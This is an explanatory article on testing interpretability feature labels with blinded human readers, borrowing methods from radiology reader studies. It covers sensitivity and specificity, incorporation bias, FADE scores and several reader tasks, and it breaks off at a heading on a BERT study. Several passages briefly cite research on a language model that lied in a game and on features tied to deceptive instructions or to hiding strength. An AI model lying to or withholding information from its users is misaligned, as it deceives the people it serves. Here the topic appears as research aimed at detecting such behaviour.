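# Blinded human evaluation of interpretability feature labels

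## Features, labels and reader studies

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers look for features, which are units of internal activity that respond to something recognisable in the input, and give each feature a short description, or label, such as "DNA sequences" or "deception". A label is a judgment, usually made by a person or another AI model after looking at some examples and deciding what they have in common. Blinded human evaluation checks these judgments by showing the material to people, called readers, while hiding anything that could bias them, such as a label that a colleague has already proposed. Radiologists have run similar experiments since the 1970s to find out how well people interpret scans, and much of their method also applies to feature labels.

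Feature labels already appear outside the research literature. Anthropic, for example, discusses "transgressive action" features in its April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Measuring a feature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, which is a single number in such a list. Its strength on an input is its value there. But neurons are awkward to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

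Researchers therefore also work with directions. A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each number in the list. Researchers multiply each number by its weight and add the results. For the list (2, −1, 3) and the weights (0.5, 1, 1), the sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. For most of the features discussed here, they then add a fixed offset and replace any negative total with zero. With an offset of −1, the feature's strength on this token is 2. On a token where the list is (1, 0, 0), the total is −0.5, so the strength is zero. In symbols, strength = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list, w the weights and b the offset. A feature fires on an input when its strength exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. Each strength applies to one token in its context, so studying whole passages also requires a rule for scoring each passage, such as taking the highest strength in it.

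The weights come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of the large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes its two layers. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, as above. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list by multiplying each feature's fixed pattern by its strength and adding the results. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and also penalises the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The paper's largest SAE, trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction was approximate, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, and roughly 65% of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

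An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features have numbers but no names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality, expressed in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Labelling matches a numbered feature to a concept, and it can go wrong even when the SAE's reconstruction is excellent.

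### How a feature gets its label

The manual method is to run a large body of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly the feature fires, and read the ones at the top, called the top-activating examples. The reader then writes down what these passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate their features with passages from the top 20, shading each token by how strongly the feature fires on it.

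That works for a few hundred features but hardly for millions, so most labels now come from language models. Peng and colleagues describe the basic method, in which a researcher gives a model texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and asks what the strong ones have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They show an "explainer" model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the tokens on which the feature fires marked and their strengths listed, and it returns a short description. They then give a "scorer" model only the description and a mix of passages, and it has to pick out the passages on which the feature fires. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

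The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top-activating examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of what made the feature fire at lower strengths. Sampling across the whole range could instead produce labels too broad to mean much. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one when a person inspects just the top examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines both approaches, using up to ten top-activating examples per feature plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero strengths. It has two language models write one-sentence labels and test each other's.

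Templeton and colleagues describe automatic labels as a kind of helpful "variable name", which seems about right for navigating millions of features but is a modest standard. In one worked example, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature whose automatic label looked partly inaccurate once its top activations were inspected.

Suppose that an SAE contains a feature whose top-activating examples include a press officer who declines to give casualty figures, a woman who keeps a diagnosis from her husband, and a company memo telling staff to leave a defect out of a report. A researcher reads them and writes "withholding information". That label fits, but so would "secrets", "bad news", or perhaps "conversations in which somebody avoids a question", and three examples are too few to determine which is best. Templeton and colleagues report similar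 features in a real model, including one for secrecy or discreteness and another for biding time and hiding strength. They also caution against reading too much into them, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

### A reader study of heart scans

In a reader study, several readers judge the same set of cases under fixed conditions. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) describe good practice for radiology in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Typical radiologists should read scans from the relevant kind of patient, in random order, without knowing which patients are ill or how common illness is in the set.

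When blood supply to part of the heart muscle fails, that part looks slightly darker on a CT scan, and doctors looking for something else easily miss it. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, Segeroth, Vosshenrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether a colour map laid over the muscle would help doctors see it. They studied 119 patients who had come to hospital with acute chest pain and had a CT scan, then an invasive angiogram (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) within 48 hours. The reference standard, meaning the answer against which the readers were scored, came from the patients' records, including electrocardiograms and blood tests for troponin. By that standard, 67 of the 119 had a heart attack or a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that the term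 "reference standard" has been replacing "gold standard", which suggests more certainty than most such answers deserve.

Six radiologists took part: two junior residents, two experienced residents and two experts. Segeroth and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups, each with one reader from every level, and also split the cases.

| | First session | Second session, at least two weeks later |
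|---|---|---|
| Reader group 1 | Cases 1–60 with colour maps, cases 61–119 without | Cases 1–60 without, cases 61–119 with |
| Reader group 2 | Cases 1–60 without colour maps, cases 61–119 with | Cases 1–60 with, cases 61–119 without |

Every reader read every case twice, once in each condition, for a total of 6 × 119 × 2 = 1,428 readings. Each time, they reported whether the heart muscle contained an abnormally dark area, which artery supplied it, and how certain they were.

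The crossed order is meant to control for memory and practice. If everyone had read the plain scans first and the coloured ones second, better results with colour might have come from remembering the scans or from practice. In the crossed design, each condition comes second equally often, so any such advantage should roughly cancel out. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found that authors often neglect memory bias. Of 68 published experiments in which memory could matter, 15 showed at least one condition in the same position to every reader.

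The two-week gap gives readers time to forget. It is close to a convention, since the median gap was 14 days among the experiments that Haygood and colleagues reviewed. The evidence for that particular length is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the studies Haygood and colleagues cite, readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, and a gap of 50 days removed conscious memory altogether. Mallett and colleagues used two months in their own study. But readers' standards can drift during a longer gap, according to *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*.

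Segeroth and colleagues say only that all readers were "blinded to these results". The phrase comes after the count of readings, but it presumably covers the angiograms and the other clinical findings. They do not say whether the readers knew that more than half of the patients were ill. Knowing this could easily have made a reader more likely to call a scan abnormal. The colour map was impossible to hide, so every reader knew which condition they were in.

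With the maps, readers on average caught 46% of the ill patients, up from 34%, and correctly cleared 75% of the others, down from 83%. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between readers. Without maps, one of the experts caught 13% of the ill patients, while one of the junior residents caught 55% but raised many more false alarms. With maps, that expert caught 45%, whereas the other expert slipped from 28% to 26%. Anyone who had run the study with only one expert would have concluded either that the maps helped a great deal or that they did nothing, depending on the expert.

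### From scans to features

Most of the medical vocabulary has a counterpart in the study of labels.

| Medical term | In the heart study | In a study of feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One of six radiologists | A person or model that judges the material |
| Case | One patient's scan | One input, such as a passage of text, judged for one feature |
| Disease | Heart attack or shortage of blood to the heart muscle | The labelled concept, such as withholding information |
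| Test | A radiologist's reading of the scan | The feature |
| Positive result | "Abnormally dark area present" | The feature fires |
| Reference standard | Angiogram, electrocardiogram and troponin | Readers' judgment of whether the passage contains the concept |

The comparison is imperfect in the last row. Segeroth and colleagues scored the readers against evidence from outside the scan. In a label study of this form, the feature is scored against the readers' judgments, because no outside test can establish what a passage means. The readers therefore act like the expert panel in the study by Mallett and colleagues, in which ten radiologists looked for growths in the colon on 107 CT scans. The reference standard in that study was agreement between two of the panel's three experienced radiologists, who also had reports from an internal examination of the colon. A panel judging passages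 for "withholding information" would have only the passages and a definition.

Cases in a label study also come at two levels, because readers judge passages and each passage belongs to a feature with a label. In the heart study, a case is one of 119 patients. When Paulo and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ones, people rated 700 passages spread over 81 labels. For conclusions about labels in general, the sample size is 81. Adding passages for the "withholding information" feature makes the verdict on that label more certain but provides no evidence about other labels.

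### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Suppose readers have correctly judged 10,000 passages drawn at random from ordinary text, without knowing where the imaginary feature fires. The invented counts are as follows.

| | Passage contains withholding | Passage does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

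- **Sensitivity** is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires: 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- **Specificity** is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature stays silent: 9,890 out of 9,900, or 99.9%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of inputs on which the feature fires that contain the concept: 40 out of 50, or 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to the radiologists. One of the experienced residents, reading without colour maps, called 32 scans abnormal, and 20 of those patients were ill, so the positive predictive value is 20/32, or 63%. Since 67 patients were ill, sensitivity is 20/67, or 30%. The resident called 40 of the 52 patients who were not ill normal, so specificity is 40/52, or 77%.

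Specificity is not very informative when a concept is rare. If the imaginary feature fired wrongly on 100 passages instead of 10, its specificity would still be 99.0%, but its positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 29%. The weakness of positive predictive value is that it depends on how common the concept is in the test set. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about disease. If half of the passages in the test set contained withholding, the original feature's positive predictive value would rise to 99.7%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

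The word "specificity" can also mislead, because interpretability researchers often use it for what medicine calls positive predictive value. Bricken and colleagues define it as the context usually being present when the feature fires. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so its positive predictive value is 81%. This figure depends heavily on activation strength, ranging from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Raising the threshold for "fires" would therefore make the label look more accurate, but the feature would miss more Arabic text.

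Sensitivity is harder to measure. A computer can find every instance of Arabic script by its characters, so Bricken and colleagues could see that the feature missed some of them, such as several occurrences of the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic feature fired. A computer can't find instances of withholding this way. Templeton and colleagues report that they had more trouble measuring sensitivity than specificity in their larger model, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, which gets harder as the concept becomes more abstract.

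## What a label claims and how readers can test it

A researcher who labels a feature "withholding information" could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Meaning for "withholding information" |
|---|---|
| Topic claim | The feature fires on text in which somebody withholds information. |
| Conduct claim | The feature fires when the model itself is withholding information from its user. |
| Effect claim | Strengthening or silencing the feature changes how much withholding there is in the model's output. |

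Top-activating examples are evidence only for the topic claim, though readers can easily take them as support for the other two. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an interview in which a press officer refuses to give casualty figures. The feature may fire strongly even though the summary leaves nothing out. Now suppose a user pastes in a list of five product defects and asks the model to repeat all of them, but the model gives only four. The model has withheld something, but nothing in the conversation describes withholding, so a feature that tracks the topic could well stay inactive. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a similar case in which most of the features with automatic labels about deception stayed inactive while a model lied in a game.

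Testing the conduct claim requires cases that differ in what the model does and in as little else as possible. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's internal activity under truthful and deceptive instructions, and reports a few features that were active almost exclusively under one or the other. This comparison tests the conduct claim much more directly than a set of passages about liars would. But the instructions also differ, so a feature that only detects a request for deception would show the same pattern. A better test would keep the prompt fixed, run the model many times, and compare the runs in which it withheld something with the runs in which it didn't.

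The effect claim can also differ from the topic claim. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes words about war more likely in the output. Someone who saw only the inputs might label it "competitive business", and someone who saw only the outputs would label it "war". The inputs and outputs together suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

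*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property, here truth or falsehood, from a model's internal activity. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's own True/False answers. Changing features aligned only with the probe mostly changed the probe's output rather than the model's answers. This result comes mainly from one layer of one model.

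Even when a feature clearly affects the output, the nature of the effect may not be obvious. If amplifying the "withholding information" feature makes a model write spy stories, its output describes more withholding, but the model isn't withholding anything from its user.

### What could serve as a reference standard

The obvious reference standard for the topic claim is the feature's measured strength on inputs that nobody used to write the label. A reader who knows the label predicts where the feature will fire, and a computer checks the prediction. This reverses the roles in the comparison with radiology, because the firing is now the right answer and the reader's understanding of the feature is being tested. Firing is easy to measure and leaves little to argue about, although for a rare concept researchers have to oversample some inputs and reweight the results (importance sampling).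 But it can't distinguish between two labels that lead readers to the same predictions. If nearly every test passage that contains withholding also contains bad news, the label "bad news" will predict firing just as well as a label about withholding. Firing alone also can't establish that the model withheld anything.

Researchers can also start with inputs that people have already marked as containing a concept and check whether the feature fires on them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, discuss an early example, Network Dissection, which compares image features with areas that people had marked, pixel by pixel, for a fixed set of concepts. They object that the method can find only concepts on the list, and that a feature may be perfectly interpretable without matching any of them. For a concept like withholding, the annotators would also have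 to agree on a definition, including whether it covers a lawyer who declines to discuss a client's case.

Researchers can also plant a feature, for instance by training a small model so that a known direction carries a known concept. Radiologists similarly use phantoms, test objects that contain artificial tumours of known size. Because the correct label for a planted feature is known, researchers can test whether readers recover it. This test is less informative about features that form in ordinary training, which may be much messier.

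Testing the effect claim requires intervening on the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set a feature's strength to zero on an input where it fires, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured how much the model's score changed for the token that the feature's weights promote most. Silencing almost anything changes the output a little, so they paired each feature with a comparison feature of matched size that fires at the same place. In 16 sets of tests on two models, silencing the original feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the original features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

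These are strong results for features tied to particular words, such as variants of "trust". But a single token's score doesn't measure an outcome like "the model left out the fifth defect". Someone has to read the output to decide whether that happened, so interventions on complicated behaviour also need readers.

An expert panel is probably unavoidable for the conduct claim. The panel would need to see what the model had been told, what the user asked and what the model answered, since the passage alone doesn't reveal an omission. But three panellists with the same bad habit could agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that their readers often labelled features by subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

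### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the evidence that produced a judgment is also part of the standard for checking it. If the doctors who settled the diagnoses in the heart study had relied on the radiologists' readings, the readings would have looked more accurate than they were. A researcher introduces the same bias by writing the label "withholding information" after reading 20 passages and then presenting the same 20 passages as proof. The passages fit the label because the researcher chose it to fit them.

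A careful study can also have this bias. Colin and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activate a feature and asked for a short description. A model then scored each description by its similarity to parts of the nine images that activate the feature most strongly. These appear to be the same nine images, so a participant who described an accidental resemblance among them would have scored well.

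Fresh test inputs remove this problem. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote labels from one part of a large text collection and tested them on another. But a similar problem can arise when researchers tune a labelling method to do well on a measure and then use that measure to show that it works. Puri and colleagues examined labels from a model trained on the descriptions that scored best on one test, which measures how well another model can predict how strongly a feature fires from its label. Many of the labels did well on that test even though their features also fired strongly on unrelated text. This problem was, if anything, worse among the 10% with the highest scores. Puri and colleagues' own labels may have the same problem, because the team used FADE to improve the prompts that produce them.

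### FADE and labels based on outputs

FADE, short for Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation, replaces the single score with four. A language model does all the reading.

For the clarity score, the language model writes passages that fit the label, and the feature should fire more strongly on these than on random passages of ordinary text. Every written passage is paired with every random one, and the score depends on the share of pairs in which the feature fires more strongly on the written passage. Doubling this share, subtracting 1 and ignoring any minus sign gives the score, so a share of 50% gives 0 and 90% gives 0.8. Responsiveness uses the same formula on real passages, which the language model has rated for whether they contain the concept.

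Purity also uses these ratings, but measures whether the strongest activations are confined to the concept. It is the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds for counting the feature as firing, weighting each threshold by the sensitivity gained there. To measure faithfulness, the researchers strengthen or weaken the feature by various amounts while the model writes, and keep the setting at which the most outputs contain the concept. If 10% of outputs contain it with the feature switched off and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.2.

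Scoring a label in several ways can show what is wrong with it when a single score would not. For example, one feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". Passages written from that label mostly failed to activate the feature, so clarity was low, but responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close to the right idea.

Puri and colleagues applied FADE to 1,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2, a small Google model. Their own labels averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity, but only about 0.2 for faithfulness. Faithfulness may be low partly because the measure misses features that suppress a concept. But the measure also takes the best of several settings and doesn't check that the resulting text still makes sense, which may raise the score. Responsiveness and purity may be too high because FADE discards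 the hard cases, passages that only partly express the concept. GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that did most of the evaluating, agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of the passages that GPT-4o put in this middle category.

FADE's clarity, responsiveness and purity measures all test the topic claim. Its faithfulness measure tests the effect claim, but only in a sense that would count spy stories as withholding. FADE has no measure that tests the conduct claim.

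Gur-Arieh and colleagues address the effect claim by writing labels differently. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn internal activity into scores for output tokens. This shows which tokens the feature promotes, and a language model writes the label from that list. To test a label, they amplify the feature while the model writes, do the same for two random features, and ask a judge model which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right for 49% of labels written from top-activating inputs and 57% of labels written from promoted tokens. On the corresponding test for inputs, labels written from inputs generally did better.

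Input and output labels often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the other 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as in "trade war". A researcher who publishes one label per feature should therefore at least say whether it describes the input or output side.

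A single automatic score may not be enough to settle these questions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several such scores for SAEs trained on image models. Two that researchers had designed to capture interpretability did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with standard measures such as reconstruction quality. They conclude that evaluation needs reference points outside the SAE, including human annotations.

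### Four tasks for readers

Most experiments with human readers use some version of four tasks.

| Task | What the reader does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | Looks at a feature's examples and rates how interpretable it is, or how well a label fits | None, because no answer is wrong |
| Choosing between two inputs | Picks the one that activates the feature more strongly | 50% |
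| Finding the intruder among five | Sees four inputs on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and picks the odd one out | 20% |
| Marking the place | Marks the part of a new input where the concept is present and the feature should fire | Depends on how much of the input the feature covers |

### Rating on a scale

Marks and colleagues used ratings to compare neurons with SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each neuron or feature, readers saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and passages with the active tokens shaded. The readers wrote a description and then rated interpretability from 0 to 100. Some of the neurons and features were sampled at random, and others were the 30 that contributed most to a task, either choosing the right verb form or classifying people's professions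 from short biographies. The mean ratings were as follows.

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for verb forms | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap between neurons and SAE features is large and appears in every row. The absolute numbers are much harder to interpret because nobody knows what a meaningless feature would have scored. A rating of 33 for random neurons could mean that neurons are somewhat interpretable, or that people can find some pattern in almost anything. The readers, whom Marks and colleagues call crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues accept that this choice of readers influenced the results and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more.

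The task only measures how meaningful a feature seems, which Colin and colleagues found can be misleading. They had people describe features from six image models and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Average confidence was highest, at 3.68, for features from DINOv2, a model that some researchers treat as a benchmark for interpretability. Yet DINOv2 ranked last both for how well people's descriptions agreed with one another and for how well people could predict where its features activate.

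Researchers still use ratings, and increasingly get them from a language model instead of people. *SAFER* (2025) studies a model that scores other models' answers during training. Humans and GPT-4o both rated 500 random features for relevance to safety. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, so GPT-4o alone then compared 100 features selected by the paper's method with 100 random ones. Using a language model makes rating much cheaper, but there is still no known right answer to check the ratings against.

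### Choosing between two inputs

A task with a right answer is more demanding. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). They drew units (neurons or their equivalents) at random from each model, 767 in all. For each unit, a reader saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, along with two new images, one from each extreme. The reader had to pick which of the new images activated the unit more. No one wrote or read a label.

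Over 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk gave more than 130,000 responses. About 76,000 passed the quality checks, which excluded people who failed obvious test questions, answered implausibly fast or took part more than once. Thirty people judged each unit. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between the nine models. Neither larger models nor more training data improved accuracy. Participants did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

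The 80% accuracy was measured with test images from the far ends of the range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with less extreme test images, starting at the 99th percentile, which is around the 12,800th image in a ranked collection of about 1.28 million. Accuracy dropped sharply with real photographs as examples and came close to 50% with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and units that were easy at the extremes were not reliably easy with less extreme images.

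The distribution of strengths had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the most extreme images do not appear to belong to a separate kind of behaviour, which would have made the harder test unfair. People seem to have learned about the very top of the range from the nine top-activating images, and not much else. This fits what Paulo and colleagues found for labels written from top-activating examples alone.

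Later work found another weakness in the task, because readers can succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the test images shows corn, the other must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues reran the task for two of the same models but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Readers should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

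These shortcuts can change how two models compare. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 comes out ahead on that measure.

Researchers have since varied the task. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the readers with a program that picks whichever test image looks more like one of the strongly activating examples. Its choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of one model and less well in later ones, which suggests that people can do some of the task by matching appearances. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version with 174 participants in which both options are the same photograph with a different part covered,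 which makes elimination harder. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) keeps the original idea by having people match clusters of 24 images, but these again come only from the extremes.

### Finding the intruder among five

The intruder task doesn't need a label, so it is convenient for checking whether a feature has a consistent meaning at all. The research group EleutherAI has used it with both people and language models as readers.

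Suppose somebody withholds bad news in four of the five passages, and the fifth, the intruder, is a recipe for lentil soup. Almost every reader will pick the recipe, but they could do so because they noticed secrets, bad news or the absence of food in the other four. A high score therefore supports the view that the four passages have something in common, but it doesn't favour the label "withholding information" over its rivals. A passage in which a doctor tells a patient bad news in full would be a better intruder for testing that label. It shares the bad news but not the withholding, so readers can pick it out only by noticing that nothing is withheld.

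### Marking where the concept is present

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with one that has no wrong option to eliminate. People studied examples of a feature and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to fire. The full study also included the written descriptions, and the 377 people who passed the checks gave about 13,400 responses.

A click's score has to account for how much of the image the feature covers, because some features fire on a small spot and others on half the image. Colin and colleagues define *p* as the share of pixels where the feature is weaker than at the clicked point, and *m* as the share where it is weaker than its average for that image. The score is 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise. If the feature is concentrated in a small area, for example, it might be below average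 on 80% of pixels, so *m* is 0.8. A click where the feature is stronger than on 90% of pixels (*p* = 0.9) then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75.

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a spot of average strength, although Colin and colleagues treat it as chance. Someone who clicked at random on the image in this example would land below average 80% of the time, scoring 0.25 on those clicks and 0.75 on the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. The score from guessing therefore still varies between features. Real people also tend to click on the main object in a picture rather than at random, so clicks from people who had never seen the feature's examples would make a better baseline.

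Median scores for the six models ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 to 0.86 for an older model trained on labelled images. Models whose features fired in more compact areas scored higher. The right answer in this task is an estimate, because Colin and colleagues inferred where a feature fires by masking parts of the image. A different method of inferring this gave broadly the same order of models.

For text, a reader could underline the words where the feature should fire. If it fires on 3 of a passage's 30 tokens, one random mark has a 10% chance of being right. In a language model, a feature's strength at a token depends on everything before it, so a feature for withholding might fire on the full stop after "We will not be releasing figures today", where few readers would think to look. A reader could also underline that sentence correctly while thinking of "refusals" or "official statements"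 rather than withholding.

Asking readers for a name as well as a location helps separate these possibilities. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to name the concept behind each of two image features, then score its presence in new images from 0 to 2. Most people correctly named the concepts "branches" and "water". But their scores had an average correlation with the measured activations of only 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", so even readers with the right name were often wrong about when the feature would fire.

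## Blinding readers and adding control material

In any of these tasks, readers who know what the researchers hope to find are more likely to find it. Someone who expects SAE features to be more interpretable than neurons will probably search harder for a pattern in passages from an SAE. Medical trials have the same problem. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites studies in which treatments appeared to work better when the people judging whether patients had improved knew who had been treated.

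Blinding means hiding this kind of information. A study can blind its readers, show the material in random order, or keep readers independent of one another, and it can do any one of these without the others. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on trials of imaging agents recommends all three.

Order matters because readers change as they work, which is why the heart study used a crossed design. Rockall, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, used a similar design when they asked radiologists to look for cancer that had spread, with and without a computer-generated map of suspicious areas. Readers were 32% faster in the second round than in the first, while the map made them only about 11% faster within the second round. The design did not blind the readers, who could see whether a map was on the screen.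 However, the team did hide which scans a second radiologist would also read, so that nobody could take extra care over those.

Independence concerns what readers know about each other. Two readers who don't know where a feature came from can still persuade each other to choose the same label. The FDA guidance treats a panel that meets to agree on an answer as a single evaluation, regardless of how many people attend.

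The word "blinded" is vague by itself. The FDA distinguishes full blinding, in which readers know nothing about the patient, from blinding to outcome, in which they may know the patient's history but not the diagnosis. It recommends that the protocol state exactly what readers will not know.

### What to hide

In a study of feature labels, researchers can hide at least six things.

| Hidden from readers | What can go wrong if they know it |
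|---|---|
| The method, such as SAE or neurons | They favour the method they expect to do better. |
| Whether the item is a feature or a control | They look for patterns in the features and dismiss them in the controls. |
| The proposed label | They notice whatever fits "withholding information" and never think of "bad news". |
| The label's automatic score | They defer to a high score, so their ratings are no longer a check on it. |
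| Firing strength | They explain away weak examples that don't fit. In a prediction task, they already have the answer. |
| Other readers' answers | They follow the majority or a senior colleague, and agreement looks stronger than it is. |

Nobody can hide all six at every stage. A reader who is judging whether a label fits has to see the label, for instance.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated how plausible an automated system's interpretations of 40 features were, without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. With the same pass mark applied to the system and both annotators, one annotator agreed with the system on 38 features and the other on 37. Because the scores were hidden, the annotators can't have agreed by deferring to them. But a well-written interpretation could get high ratings from both people and an automatic scorer without being right. Swapping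 some interpretations between features would test this, because careful readers should reject the ones that belong to a different feature.

### Anthropic's 2023 rating

Bricken and colleagues used a blinded reader to compare SAE features with neurons in a small language model. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, did all the scoring, using a rubric he had written with a colleague. To avoid relying on top-activating examples, the team divided each feature's or neuron's range of activation strengths into 11 equal intervals and sampled from these. Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately, for a total of 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half each.

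He first formed an interpretation from the passages and from the output tokens that the feature promotes. He then gave points as follows.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
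| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These add up to 15, but the maximum is 14. A perfect score for the promoted tokens means they all fit, so the item about misfits doesn't apply.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though they call this cut-off very subjective.

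A gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to explain as noise, and Jermyn's scores of zero show that he didn't see patterns everywhere. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude used an explanation of each one to tell promoted tokens from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The absolute score of 12 is less reliable because Jermyn formed each interpretation from much the same evidence that he then scored it against, a form of incorporation bias, and because he had a stake in the result.

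It is also doubtful that the blinding held. Each SAE feature fires on a tiny share of tokens, whereas a neuron probably fires on many more, so a page of neuron examples may look busier. Jermyn had presumably seen many examples of both. The most obvious clue to a neuron is a jumble of unrelated passages, which researchers cannot hide because it is what the study measures. They can remove other clues, such as the number of active tokens in a passage or the scale of the activation strengths.

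*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two language models as readers. They saw 25 features from each of three SAEs under anonymous IDs, sampled so that each SAE contributed a similar mix of frequently and rarely firing features. The actual firing rates could still differ if the researchers defined "frequent" separately for each SAE. The readers found a concept for all the features from a standard SAE and for 84% of those from the most heavily compressed one. These results are difficult to interpret without knowing how often the same readers would find a concept in something meaningless.

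### The BERT study

Researchers can hide whether an item is a feature only if some of the items are not features. If every item is a real feature, readers know to expect a pattern, even when the items are numbered anonymously. Blinding therefore needs control material, such as random inputs or random directions.

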